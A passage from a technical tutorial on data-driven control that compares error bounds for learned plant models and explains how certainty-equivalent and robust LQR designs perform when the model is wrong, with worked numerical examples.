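The error of the fitted linear model is (a − â)x + (b − b̂)u, where â and b̂ are the estimates. A radius of 0.025 therefore gives

|e(x, u)| ≤ 0.025 √(x² + u²)

This is a proportional error bound, which shrinks to zero as the state and input approach the target. It is more often written |e| ≤ c_x|x| + c_u|u|. A constant bound instead gives one number for a whole region, which here would be 0.035 for all states and inputs between −1 and 1.

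An engineer can always turn a proportional bound into a constant one, but not the other way round. A constant bound is enough to guarantee an invariant set, but convergence to the target itself needs a proportional one, as the earlier example of a plant that responds to 2u showed. *Stability Guarantees for Data-Driven Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) derives both forms for the same predictor. Near the target, the proportional form shrinks to a small fixed offset, orders of magnitude below the constant bound.

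A proportional bound requires the model to be exact at the target. A linear model of a linear plant meets this condition automatically. For other models, the engineer has to know the equilibrium in advance, since noisy data can't determine it exactly. For example, a hundred measurements at the target with a noise level of 0.1 still leave an uncertainty of about 0.02 in the predicted next state.

Either form can come with a probability attached, and the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on what the probability refers to. "With probability 95%, the bound holds at every state and input" means that the data the engineer collects has a 95% chance of giving a bound that holds everywhere. If it does, a proof that uses the bound is valid for as long as the plant stays the same. "At each state, the bound holds with probability 95%" is weaker, because it allows the bound to fail at some state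 for every data set, and the loop may reach that state. If the 95% applies to each new time step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a violation is 0.6%.

### Gaussian processes and the norm that data can't supply

When the form of the dynamics is unknown, many researchers use Gaussian process regression. Its prediction μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measured outputs. The weights come from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that specifies how strongly the outputs at two points should resemble each other. The method also returns a standard deviation for each prediction, which grows with distance from the data. Engineers usually tune the kernel's parameters, such as the length scale over which outputs stay similar, by maximising the likelihood of the data. (Here x stands for everything the prediction depends on, so it may include the input.)

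The standard deviation describes a random function drawn according to the kernel, whereas the plant is one fixed function f. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, give a bound for the fixed case:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B σ̃(x) + η(x) for all x in the region at once, with probability at least 1 − δ

The factor σ̃(x) is the part of the standard deviation that remains after removing the contribution of noise, so it is large where data are missing. The term η(x) accounts for the noise and depends heavily on what the engineer knows about it. If 100 grid points cover the region and δ is 5%, the main factor in η is 4.2 when the engineer knows that the noise's tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, and 63 when the engineer knows only the variance.

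B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the kernel's space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Roughly, this norm is large for functions that vary quickly compared with the kernel's length scale. The theorem assumes that B is known, and this assumption is the weak point of nearly every guarantee based on a Gaussian process. An engineer can compute the norm of the smoothest function that fits exact data, but this is only a lower limit, because the true function may vary more between the samples. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) calls finding a reliable upper limit that isn't too conservative an open problem, and describes the common practice of multiplying the fitted norm by a safety factor. This practice fails if every measurement happens to be zero, because the fitted norm and any multiple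 of it are then zero, even if the function has a bump between two samples.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) state in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that such heuristics invalidate all the safety guarantees built on them. They propose sampling the function on finer and finer grids, computing the fitted norm each time and extrapolating to the limit. This requires noise-free samples and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel demands, and it does not cover the popular Gaussian kernel. The method suits cases such as replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation, where a computer can evaluate the target function exactly, but not a physical plant with noisy sensors.

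Some papers do not derive an error bound. *Data-Driven Boundary Control of Distributed Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) assumes that the error of its Gaussian process model stays below a fixed limit with high probability, and proves that the plant's energy eventually stays bounded. Anyone who applies the result still has to find the limit. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) goes further than most by bounding the derivative of the model error as well as the error itself, which limits how much the error can change between nearby states. The derivative bound lets it remove the leftover offset of earlier designs, though again only with high probability.

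The kernel is also an assumption, and the error bound depends on it. With a Gaussian kernel and a single exact measurement at x = 0, the bound at x = 0.5 is 0.47B if the assumed length scale is 1 and 0.99B if it is 0.25.

Schoellig and colleagues show how the choice of basis functions or kernel parameters affects a learned model's predictions and uncertainty bands. In their example, a car drives on terrain with the height profile 0.01 cos(18p), where p is the position, and the data have a gap. A regression that uses periodic functions of the right frequency predicts the terrain correctly across the gap. A Gaussian process with well-tuned parameters doesn't recover the shape there, but its uncertainty band widens, as it should. With the wrong periodic functions or badly chosen kernel parameters, the predictions are biased and the bands are too narrow. The engineer can't tell this from the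 output, because the band is calculated from the same wrong assumption as the prediction.

### Neural networks rarely come with a valid bound

Engineers train a neural network as a dynamics model by adjusting its weights to minimise the mean squared error of its one-step predictions. The training error is a weak indicator of the error at a particular new state. A common way to bound that error uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. For a network with standard activation functions, the product of the largest singular values of its weight matrices is a valid Lipschitz constant, and training can keep that product small.

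However, a bound on the model error also needs a Lipschitz constant for the plant. If zᵢ is the sample closest to a new point z, and the samples are free of noise, then

|e(z)| ≤ |e(zᵢ)| + (L_plant + L_network) |z − zᵢ|

The network's Lipschitz constant can be calculated, but the plant's has to come from prior knowledge. Even with both constants, a tight bound takes many samples. The example plant's constant is 1.56 with respect to the state and input together. If the network has the same constant and fits every sample perfectly, matching the 0.035 that least squares achieved with 300 noisy samples takes a grid of about 16,000 noise-free ones. With a total of six states and inputs instead of two, a grid with the same spacing has about four trillion points. Least squares needs far fewer samples because it uses the knowledge that the plant is linear.

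Another argument relies on universal approximation, the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) combines it with an assumed limit on the identification error to prove that the tracking error ends up bounded. But the theorem guarantees only that good weights exist, not that training found them, and it gives no numerical error bound.

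Ensembles are a popular substitute. The engineer trains several networks from different random starting weights and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The disagreement helps identify unfamiliar states, but networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Schoellig and colleagues still describe getting reliable uncertainty estimates for such models as non-trivial.

Statistical learning theory offers bounds for trained models, but they usually limit the average loss, which may not be enough for a stability proof. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, recalls a standard bound for algorithms whose loss changes by at most η when one training sample is replaced. If losses lie between 0 and 1, there are N = 10,000 independent samples and η is 1/N, then with 95% confidence the average loss on new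 data from the same source exceeds the training loss by at most 0.05. However, an average loss of 0.01 is compatible with a loss of 1 at one state in a hundred, and a stability proof can fail at that state.

### Koopman models

A Koopman model makes nonlinear dynamics look linear by adding functions of the state as extra coordinates. Consider a plant with two states:

y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t)

z(t+1) = 1.2 z(t) + y(t)²

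With s = y² as a third coordinate, s(t+1) = 0.81 s(t) and z(t+1) = 1.2 z(t) + s(t), so the dynamics are exactly linear. In practice, the engineer picks a list of functions, called a dictionary, evaluates them on the data and fits a matrix by least squares, a procedure called extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD).

If an input u acts on y, the new coordinate becomes (0.9y + u)², or 0.81s + 1.8yu + u², which a linear model can't represent because of the product yu. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) concludes that linear Koopman models generally can't represent controlled nonlinear plants accurately, despite their popularity in practice, and that guarantees require bilinear models, which include products of the input and the lifted state. Even a bilinear model omits the u² term, but that term shrinks with the square of the sampling period.

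One of the two remaining errors, the learning error, comes from having finite data. SafEDMD, an EDMD variant that Strässer and colleagues describe, has a proportional bound on this error. Each of the bound's constants is the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√(δd), where d is the number of samples and δ the failure probability, and a term for the sampling period. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% without loosening the bound therefore takes 50 times as much data, whereas in the least-squares bounds δ appears only inside a logarithm.

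The projection error arises because a finite dictionary usually isn't closed. In the example above, y² at the next step is a multiple of y² now, but for most plants each new function produces others outside the dictionary. Many papers assume that this error is zero. A version of EDMD that builds its dictionary from a kernel has a deterministic, proportional bound on the total error, but its number of coordinates grows with the number of samples. Strässer and colleagues concede that both bounds may be hard to compute for an unknown plant and are mainly a guide to how the error scales. The bounds hold only on the region that the data cover, and rigorous bounds for noisy output measurements remain an open problem.

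### Using recorded data in place of a model

For linear plants, an engineer can predict the next state directly from recorded data, without estimating a model. Suppose the example plant runs without disturbances from x = 1. The input 0 takes it to 1.2, and the input 1 then takes it to 2.44. Written as (state, input, next state), the two records are (1, 0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1, 2.44). To predict the effect of the input −1.2 at x = 1, the engineer adds 2.44 times the first record to −1.2 times the second. The result is (1, −1.2, 0), so the predicted next state is 0, which is correct. The engineer didn't need to estimate the coefficient 1.2.

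Willems' fundamental lemma generalises this to whole trajectories. If the plant is linear and controllable, and the recorded input was varied enough, the possible trajectories of length L are exactly the weighted sums of length-L windows cut from the record. The input is varied enough if the matrix whose columns are its windows of L + n consecutive values, where n is the number of states, has full row rank. A predictive controller can then search over the weights instead of simulating a model. For unstable plants, an extension of the lemma allows the engineer to combine several short records.

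The rank condition implies a minimum amount of data. With m inputs, a prediction horizon of L steps and T past steps to pin down the current state, the record needs at least

(m + 1)(L + T + n) − 1

samples. Schoellig and colleagues test this on their car, which has one input and two states, with L = 20 and T = 4, so the minimum is 51. On flat terrain, where the car is a linear plant, the controller matches one that uses the exact model as soon as it has 51 samples, and further data bring no improvement. With far fewer, the controller's optimisation problem has no solution.

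The match disappears on bumpy terrain with measurement noise. The controller needs more data to stabilise the car, and some error remains however much data it has. With noisy data, many different weights reproduce the recent past but lead to different predictions, so the controller has to penalise large weights, and someone has to tune the penalty. When the penalty is well tuned, the controller approaches the performance of a predictive controller whose model wrongly assumes flat ground. The lemma therefore lets the engineer skip fitting a model, but it still assumes linearity, and with noisy data the engineer again needs an error bound.

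### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration gives any predictor, including a neural network, an error bound without assuming anything about the plant's smoothness or the shape of the noise. The engineer sets aside n data points not used in training and computes a score for each, such as the distance between the predicted and actual next state. For a failure rate α, the bound on a new score is the kth smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 calibration scores and α = 5%, it is the 95th smallest.

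The guarantee holds because a new score from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it falls at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 95%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states the exact condition, exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new scores does not change their joint probability.

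The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new samples. An unlucky set of 99 can produce a threshold that covers only 91% of new cases. To be 95% confident that the threshold covers at least 95%, the engineer has to assume the scores are independent and use the second-largest of the 99 as the threshold instead of the fifth-largest. For control, it is better to score whole trajectories, for example by the largest error along each. The guarantee then covers an entire run instead of a single step, but each calibration score requires a full experiment.

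### Feedback changes the distribution of errors

Engineers usually measure the error to design a better controller. The new controller takes the system to different states and applies different inputs, so the new scores no longer come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold is therefore valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data.

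In the earlier example, the model has u where the plant has 3u. The threshold would be at most 0.1 no matter how many samples the engineer collected, but the new controller produces an error of 1.59 at x = 1.

The shift can occur even if the plant stays within the states covered by the training data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a controller that moves among other agents and predicts their motion. The controller calibrates its predictions and widens its safety distance accordingly, but the other agents react to its new behaviour, so the calibration becomes out of date. The paper proposes searching for a safety distance that stays valid after all the agents have adapted to it.

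If the engineer knows how much the change of policy can raise a score, they can restore the guarantee by adding that amount to the threshold. The policy-update paper does this, assuming that a limit on the increase exists for any two policies. Suppose the example plant responds to 1.2u where the model has u, and the gain rises from 0.3 to 0.794. Without disturbances, the largest error in a run that starts at x = 1 rises from 0.06 to 0.16, so the threshold needs an extra 0.10. But calculating the 0.10 requires knowing that the model error is 0.2u, which would make the calibration unnecessary.

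Another option is to reweight each calibration trajectory by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one, if that ratio is known. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls the problem feedback covariate shift, because the policy depends on past data and determines future data, and notes that ordinary reweighting does not explicitly account for this dependence. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that the weights are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly in high dimensions. The weights can also become very large. If the new policy makes every step of a 50-step trajectory 1.2 times as likely, that trajectory gets a weight of about 9,100, and a few such trajectories can determine the threshold. Reweighting cannot help if the old policy never applied the inputs that the new one uses, because the calibration data then contain no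 trajectories with those inputs.

The same shift undermines other bounds, except those whose assumptions extend beyond the data. If the plant is linear, the least-squares bound holds at x = 10 even though every sample had |x| below 1. A bound from a Koopman model or a kernel holds only on a specified region, so the engineer must also prove that the loop stays inside it.

### What to ask of a claimed bound

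It helps to identify first which inputs to an error bound came from outside the data. There is always at least one, such as the noise level, the norm B or the plant's Lipschitz constant, and sometimes it is a structural choice like a dictionary. If the paper or supplier derives the input from physics, the bound may well be sound. If it is a number from a fit with a safety factor, it is reasonable to double it and check whether the final guarantee still holds.

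The bound must also cover the quantity that the later proof uses. In the terrain example, a model that assumes flat ground gets the height wrong by at most 0.01. But the car's acceleration depends on the slope, which reaches 0.18. On a slope that steep, gravity accelerates the car by up to 1.7 units, while the motor can supply at most 8. Likewise, a one-step bound doesn't directly limit the error of a longer forecast. On the example plant without feedback, an error of 0.01 per step can grow to 0.26 after ten steps.

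If the data were collected under a different controller from the one that will run in operation, the engineer needs either an argument that the error bound carries over or fresh tests under the new controller. Such tests can disprove a bound more easily than they can confirm it. If 300 independent samples all satisfy the bound, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of cases. In a loop that runs 100 times a second, that still allows an average of one failure every second.

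## Designing a controller for a learned linear model

An engineer with a fitted model and a bound on its error can design a controller in two ways. The first, called certainty equivalence, is to ignore the bound and compute the LQR gain as if the model were exact. The second, called robust design, is to look for a controller that works for every plant within the bound.

### What a wrong coefficient costs

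If the example plant has noise of unit variance and the cost is the long-run average of x² + u², the optimal gain of 0.794 achieves a cost of 1.952. This equals the earlier p because the average cost is p times the noise variance. An engineer might know that the input coefficient is 1 but have the wrong value for the state coefficient, which is actually 1.2. The table shows the LQR gain for several wrong values and each gain's effect on the real plant.

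| Coefficient in the model | Gain | Loop factor on the model | Loop factor on the plant | Cost on the plant | Compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (correct) | 0.794 | 0.406 | 0.406 | 1.95 | optimal |
| 1.1 | 0.703 | 0.397 | 0.497 | 1.98 | 1.6% more |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.582 | 2.09 | 7% more |
| 0.8 | 0.462 | 0.338 | 0.738 | 2.66 | 36% more |
| 0.6 | 0.327 | 0.273 | 0.873 | 4.66 | 2.4 times |
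| 0.4 | 0.208 | 0.192 | 0.992 | 65.6 | 34 times |
| 0.3 | 0.153 | 0.147 | 1.047 | infinite | unstable |

Small errors in the model's coefficient raise the real cost only slightly, but the increase grows without bound as the coefficient falls toward 0.386, below which the loop is unstable. This problem can't be detected from the model alone, because the loop factor it predicts improves down the table while the real one gets worse. A plant with a coefficient of 0.4 would settle by itself, so the LQR calculation uses little input and predicts a cost of 1.08, when the real cost is 65.6.

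Overestimating the coefficient is safer than underestimating it. Estimates of 2.0 and 0.4 are both off by 0.8, but the controller designed from the 2.0 estimate has a control cost only 2.2 times the optimum.

The model error a loop can tolerate also depends on the cost function. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) gives an example in which the plant's coefficient is 1.05 and the cost weights the input a thousand times as heavily as the state. The optimal controller then uses barely more input than it needs to stabilise the plant. If the model's coefficient is 1.01, the resulting gain is 0.042 and the real loop factor is 1.008. This is above 1, so an error of 0.04 destabilises the loop, while the earlier example plant tolerates an error of 0.8.

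### Why the loss is quadratic at first

In the first rows of the table, doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that this holds for every linear plant that some input can stabilise, once the error is small enough. Write the plant as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), and suppose that the estimates of the matrices A and B are each within ε of the truth. The cost J of the certainty equivalent controller then satisfies

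J − J* ≤ 200 σ² d Γ⁹ τ²/(1 − γ²) × f(ε)²

where J* is the optimal cost, σ² the noise variance and d the number of inputs. Γ is 1 plus the largest of the norms of A, B, the optimal gain and the matrix P, which plays the role of p. The numbers τ and γ describe how quickly the optimal loop settles: after t steps, an initial deviation has shrunk to at most τγᵗ times its size. Finally, f(ε) is a bound on the error in P, and it is proportional to ε for small ε. The theorem applies only if the right-hand side is below σ².

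The argument has three steps. P depends smoothly on A and B, so an error of ε in the model shifts it by an amount proportional to ε. The gain minimises a quadratic function built from A, B and P, so it shifts in proportion too. The last step is where the square comes from. At the optimal gain the cost has its minimum, where its slope is zero, so a small shift in the gain has only a second-order effect. For the example plant the exact expression is

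J(k) − J* = (1 + p) (k − k*)² / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)

with k* = 0.794. The numerator produces the quadratic loss. The denominator is nearly constant for small errors but goes to zero as the loop approaches instability, which explains the jump from 4.66 to 65.6 in the table. Close to the optimum, the loss from an error of ε in the coefficient 1.2 is about 3ε².

Since least-squares errors fall as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, the excess cost falls as 1/N. Suppose the engineer estimates both coefficients of the example plant from one-step experiments with states and inputs between −1 and 1, this time with unit noise. The typical excess cost is about 2% of the optimal cost with 300 experiments and about 0.2% with 3,000.

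The constants in the theorem are far more pessimistic. For an error in the coefficient 1.2 alone, the bound is about 15 million times ε², while the true factor is 3. The theorem requires ε to be below 0.00026, although the real loop tolerates an underestimate of 0.81. Reaching that accuracy would take nearly 200 million of the one-step experiments. Mania and colleagues also give a version with an explicit expression for f(ε) that contains Γ to the fifteenth power. They chose a short formula over a tight one, and Tsiamis and colleagues note that large numerical constants are typical of finite-sample bounds. The theorem is useful for its rate and for showing which properties make a plant sensitive, but an engineer needs a direct calculation to certify a particular loop.

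No fixed limit on model error works for all plants. If the true plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.01u(t), an error of 0.01 in the input coefficient can produce a model in which the input has no effect. No controller stabilises that model, so there is no LQR gain to compute.

### Designing for every plant within the error bound

Suppose the model's estimate of the coefficient is 0.4 and the engineer knows that it may be wrong by up to 0.9, so the true coefficient lies between −0.5 and 1.3. The gain with the lowest worst-case cost over this range is also 0.4, and it keeps the loop factor between −0.9 and 0.9 for every plant in the range. Its cost on the real plant is 3.22, 65% above the optimum. That is a large loss, but certainty equivalence with the same model has a cost 34 times the optimum.

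Minimising the worst-case cost is computationally intractable in general when the model consists of matrices rather than single numbers. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) uses a conservative approximation that a computer can solve. The approximation relies on system level synthesis, which optimises the closed loop's responses to a disturbance and then recovers the controller from them.

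On the example plant with the optimal gain, a unit disturbance produces the states 1, 0.406, 0.165, ... and the inputs −0.794, −0.323, −0.131, .... Any pair of sequences that starts from the state 1, obeys x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and decays to zero comes from some stabilising controller. The designer can therefore search over the sequences instead of the gain. This search is easier because the plant's equation is a linear constraint on the sequences, whereas the cost is a complicated function of the gain. The problem becomes convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

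The designed responses obey the model's equation, and the plant's differs from it by the model error. This difference acts as the block Δ of the small-gain theorem. Let h be an upper bound on its gain, which the engineer can calculate from the error bound and the designed responses. If h is below 1, the controller stabilises the plant, and

√(cost on the plant) ≤ √(cost on the model) / (1 − h)

The method minimises the right-hand side, trading some performance on the model for a smaller h. If no responses keep h below 1, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, which means the error bound is too large for this method.

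Dean and colleagues prove that the relative excess in the square root of the cost is at most

5 (ε_A + ε_B ‖K*‖) Ψ

as long as this expression is at most 1. Here ε_A and ε_B bound the errors in A and B, K* is the optimal gain, and Ψ is the largest factor by which the optimal loop amplifies a disturbance, 1.68 on the example plant. If only the coefficient 1.2 is uncertain, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.12, about 450 times as much as the theorem for certainty equivalence. The price is a bound that is linear in the error. At an error of 0.01 it limits the excess cost to 18%, while the actual excess of certainty equivalence is 0.015%.

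In simulation, they compared the two designs on a slightly unstable plant with three weakly coupled states, an input for each state, and a cost that penalises inputs a thousand times as heavily as states. They repeated the identification 100 times. With 60 experiments of six steps each, certainty equivalence stabilised the plant in only about 80 of the 100 cases. When it stabilised the plant, it often performed better than the robust controllers. The engineer cannot tell the good cases from the bad by looking at the certainty equivalent controller's performance on the model.

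Their robust controllers also improved by nearly a factor of ten when they dropped the trade-off and simply minimised the cost on the model, requiring only h ≤ 0.999. Mania and colleagues attribute this to the fact that, once the error is small, the stability requirement no longer affects the solution and the method returns the certainty equivalent controller.

The excess cost of a robust design can also be quadratic in the model uncertainty. Suppose the engineer knows that the example plant's coefficient is within 0.1 of 1.2 and minimises the worst-case cost. This gives the LQR gain for 1.3, whose cost on the real plant is 1.5% above the optimum. If the range is half as wide, the excess falls to 0.4%. The robust gain differs from the optimal gain in proportion to the uncertainty, and because the cost is flat near its minimum, the excess is quadratic, as before. Fujinami and colleagues prove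 a 1/N rate for a robust design that minimises the worst-case gap to the optimum. The slower rate in the 2017 result came from its method of analysis, though robust design may still have a larger constant.

### Margins on the model and margins on the plant

An LQR design comes with stability margins. If the engineer calculates them from a learned model, they describe how far the plant can differ from that model without losing stability. The model's error already accounts for part of that allowed difference.

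The calculation can be misleading. For the model with the coefficient 0.4, it implies that the loop would remain stable even if the actuator failed completely, because the modelled plant is stable without control. On the real plant, the same controller fails if the actuator loses 4% of its strength.

A stability radius makes the correction simple. This is the distance from a plant to the nearest plant that the controller fails to stabilise. If the true plant lies within ε of the model, then by the triangle inequality its own radius is at least the model's radius minus ε. For an uncertain coefficient, the radius on the example plant is 1 minus the size of the loop factor:

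- **Model 1.1.** The radius on the model is 0.603. Subtracting the error of 0.1 leaves 0.503.
- **Model 0.4.** The radius on the model is 0.808 and the error is 0.8, which leaves 0.008.
- **Model 0.3.** The radius on the model is 0.853, but the error is 0.9. The guarantee is gone, and the real loop is in fact unstable.

The engineer knows only a bound on the error, and has to subtract that bound from the distance between the estimated plant and the nearest plant that the controller fails to stabilise. When both coefficients are uncertain, this is the Euclidean distance between the pairs (a, b). With the estimates 1.1 and 1, it is 0.49. If the confidence region has a radius of 0.025, as in the earlier least-squares example with a noise level of 0.1, the controller stabilises the true plant with a margin of 0.47, with 95% confidence.

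Gain margins must also hold for every coefficient the plant might have. With the model's coefficient of 1.1, the loop is stable if the actual input is between 0.14 and 2.99 times the intended one. If the true coefficient may be anywhere between 1.0 and 1.2, the engineer can guarantee stability only between 0.28 and 2.84 times the intended input.

For plants with many states, the small-gain theorem gives a similar test. A controller K designed on the model stabilises the true plant if

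(ε_A + ε_B ‖K‖) Ψ̂ < 1

where Ψ̂ is the peak amplification from disturbances to the state, calculated on the model. The left-hand side contains only known quantities. The amount by which it falls short of 1 shows how much of the tolerance remains for other errors, such as changes in the plant after the experiment.

Dean and colleagues point out that this kind of test works for any controller, including a certainty equivalent one. With the model 1.1 and an error bound of 0.1, h is 0.166, so their inequality guarantees a cost of at most 2.55. The actual cost is 1.98. An engineer can therefore use the simpler certainty equivalent design and still have a certificate. The test is conservative, like other small-gain tests. If a design narrowly fails it, structured singular value analysis may still certify the design, because that analysis uses more of what the engineer knows about the error.

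### When the sensors don't measure the whole state

In the partially observed case, the designer treats both the model and the state estimate as exact. Treating the estimate as exact is also called certainty equivalence. It loses no performance on a known linear plant with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, which is why LQG is optimal there. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the performance loss on nonlinear plants with sufficiently smooth dynamics and costs.

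Mania and colleagues prove that the quadratic rate still holds for errors in the model. The controller now also needs estimates of the Kalman filter gain and of the matrix C, which relates the state to the measurements. Measurements alone can't determine the state's coordinate system, so the theorem compares the estimates with the true values after a suitable rotation.

This result is compatible with Doyle's counterexample, in which a tiny error destabilises an LQG loop, because the theorem's constants depend on the plant. They include Γ²⁶ and 1/(1 − γ²)⁵, and are enormous when the loop is fragile. The quadratic law then holds only for errors too small to matter in practice.

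Lee and colleagues studied a discrete-time system related to Doyle's plant, where the constants can be large. If σ is both the control penalty and the variance of the measurement noise, a small enough error ε in the input coefficient adds about 1,024 σ^(−3/2) ε² to the cost. As σ shrinks toward zero, the factor multiplying ε² grows without bound, even though the optimal cost approaches a finite limit.

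The loop's tolerance shrinks even faster. A direct calculation shows that for small σ, raising the input gain by a fraction of about σ/8 destabilises the loop. With σ = 0.0001, this is one part in 80,000. Certainty equivalence therefore produces an unstable loop if the engineer underestimates the input coefficient by more than that. Measuring both states helps a great deal, but Lee and colleagues find that the discrete-time LQR loop for the same plant still tolerates an increase of less than 2√σ, or 2% here.

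Other plants are hard to learn for more ordinary reasons. One example has a non-minimum-phase response, which means that its output first moves the wrong way when the input changes. A number ξ measures how far the plant is from having a motion that the sensor cannot detect, and the difficulty grows as ξ goes to zero. Halving ξ multiplies the optimal cost by 8 and the excess cost from learning by 16, so the relative loss doubles for the same amount of data.

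In another example, a single sensor reads the first state plus s times the second. As s grows, the optimal cost approaches 28, so the task doesn't get much harder. But the controller becomes more sensitive to the unknown coefficient while the data become less informative about it, and doubling s multiplies the data requirement by eight. Adding a random probing signal with ten times the standard deviation of the plant's noise cuts the requirement by about a factor of ten but doesn't change how it grows with s.

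*Finite-Data Performance Guarantees for the Output-Feedback Control of an Unknown System* (2018) applies robust design to plants whose state is not fully measured. It fits a finite list of response coefficients to input and output data, then designs one controller for all plants within the error bound. For small errors, its bound on the loss grows linearly with the error, as in the fully measured case, but it goes to infinity as the error approaches a limit set by the closed loop.

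The engineer can also learn a model without predicting the measurements. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train an internal state to predict only the costs over several future steps, then design an LQR controller in this state as if it were exact. They prove that, with enough data, the result is close to optimal for tasks of fixed length. They assume that the plant is stable without control, that inputs can steer every state and that every state eventually affects the cost. The second part of the work, under the same title (2026), extends the approach to tasks without an end, where the controller uses only a fixed number of past measurements. The effect of older measurements enters the loop as an extra disturbance, which a longer memory reduces.

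### Which design to use

Fujinami and colleagues made the most direct comparison of certainty equivalence and robust design, for plants whose full state is measured. With enough data, certainty equivalence achieves the best possible rate, with a constant within a fixed factor of the best possible. Their bound for robust design also falls as 1/N but can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown coefficients. They conjecture that this gap is real.

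With little data, the order reverses in favour of robust design. For certainty equivalence, the number of samples the analysis requires before a guarantee applies grows with the tenth power of the norm of P. For robust design, it grows with the fourth power, or with 1/r² if that is larger, where r describes how wide a range of plants one LQR gain can stabilise. In the example with the heavily penalised input, P is 112, so the tenth power is about 3 × 10²⁰ and the fourth is about 1.6 × 10⁸.

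These figures are sufficient numbers of samples, and the true requirements may be far lower. The value of r shows how loose such theory can be. A general result by Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, guarantees r = 2 × 10⁻¹³ for this plant, but a short direct calculation gives 0.75. (Their paper's main subject is learning during operation, where a form of certainty equivalence with added random inputs achieves the best possible growth of the accumulated extra cost.)

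The 2025 paper also analyses domain randomisation, a popular method in robotics that lies between the other two. The designer draws many plants from a distribution around the estimate and minimises the average cost over them. This average is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise a noticeable share of the plants, so minimising it also enforces stability across the distribution. For the example plant with a coefficient anywhere between −0.5 and 1.3, the method gives a gain of 0.38 and a cost 78% above the optimum, close to the worst-case design's 65%.

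Fujinami and colleagues prove that domain randomisation matches the best rate if the designer samples uniformly from the confidence region, which shrinks as data accumulate. They tested all three methods 500 times on the three-state plant from the 2017 paper. Robust design and domain randomisation both stabilised the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomisation caught up with certainty equivalence, and robust design improved more slowly. On a simulated pendulum, domain randomisation did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce. A theorem supports robust design's advantage with little data, but so far only experiments support domain randomisation's. Domain randomisation is easier to extend to large or nonlinear plants, because it needs only simulations and gradients.

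A sensible first step is therefore to compute the certainty equivalent controller and apply the small-gain test with the error bound. If the controller passes by a wide margin, there is little reason to use anything more complicated. If it fails, a robust design or domain randomisation may still stabilise every plant within the bound. If even robust synthesis is infeasible, the engineer needs better data, and an unstable plant needs a stabilising controller before a long experiment can start. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) points out that existing certainty equivalent methods for learning during operation need either an initial stabilising policy or extremely small initial errors, and proposes an adaptive controller that avoids this requirement.

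For fragile LQG loops, changing the objective may help more than changing the treatment of uncertainty. Oranc and Phillips describe adding fictitious noise, and Lee and colleagues mention H∞ control, which limits the worst-case amplification of disturbances. Both methods give up some performance on the original cost in exchange for tolerance to model error.

The rates for all these methods assume that the true plant belongs to the family of models the engineer fits. If it doesn't, the excess cost eventually stops falling. Suppose the engineer fixes the example plant's input coefficient at 0.8, perhaps from a data sheet, and estimates only the other one. With independent random inputs, the estimate converges to the correct value of 1.2, but the controller's cost stays 1.9% above the optimum however long the experiment runs. On Lee and colleagues' version of Doyle's plant, a similar mistake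 can raise the cost by an arbitrarily large amount. A confidence region from least squares doesn't account for this error, so the engineer has to add an allowance for it before running the small-gain test.

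## Carrying a stability proof from a nonlinear model to the plant

A small-gain test on a linear model compares the model error with the error the loop can tolerate. For a nonlinear model, an engineer can make a similar comparison with a Lyapunov function V. V has to decrease in closed loop on the model by more than the model error can increase it.

### The transfer argument

Write f̂(x) for the model's prediction of the next state when the policy chooses the input, and e(x) for the model error under that policy. Without disturbances, the plant's next state is f̂(x) + e(x). The engineer starts with a proof that V decreases on the model:

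V(f̂(x)) ≤ V(x) − α(|x|)

If L is a Lipschitz constant of V, moving the next state by e(x) raises V by at most L|e(x)|:

V(f̂(x) + e(x)) ≤ V(f̂(x)) + L|e(x)|

Adding the two inequalities gives a statement about the plant:

V(f̂(x) + e(x)) ≤ V(x) − α(|x|) + L|e(x)|

The stability proof therefore survives at every state where α(|x|) is larger than L|e(x)|.

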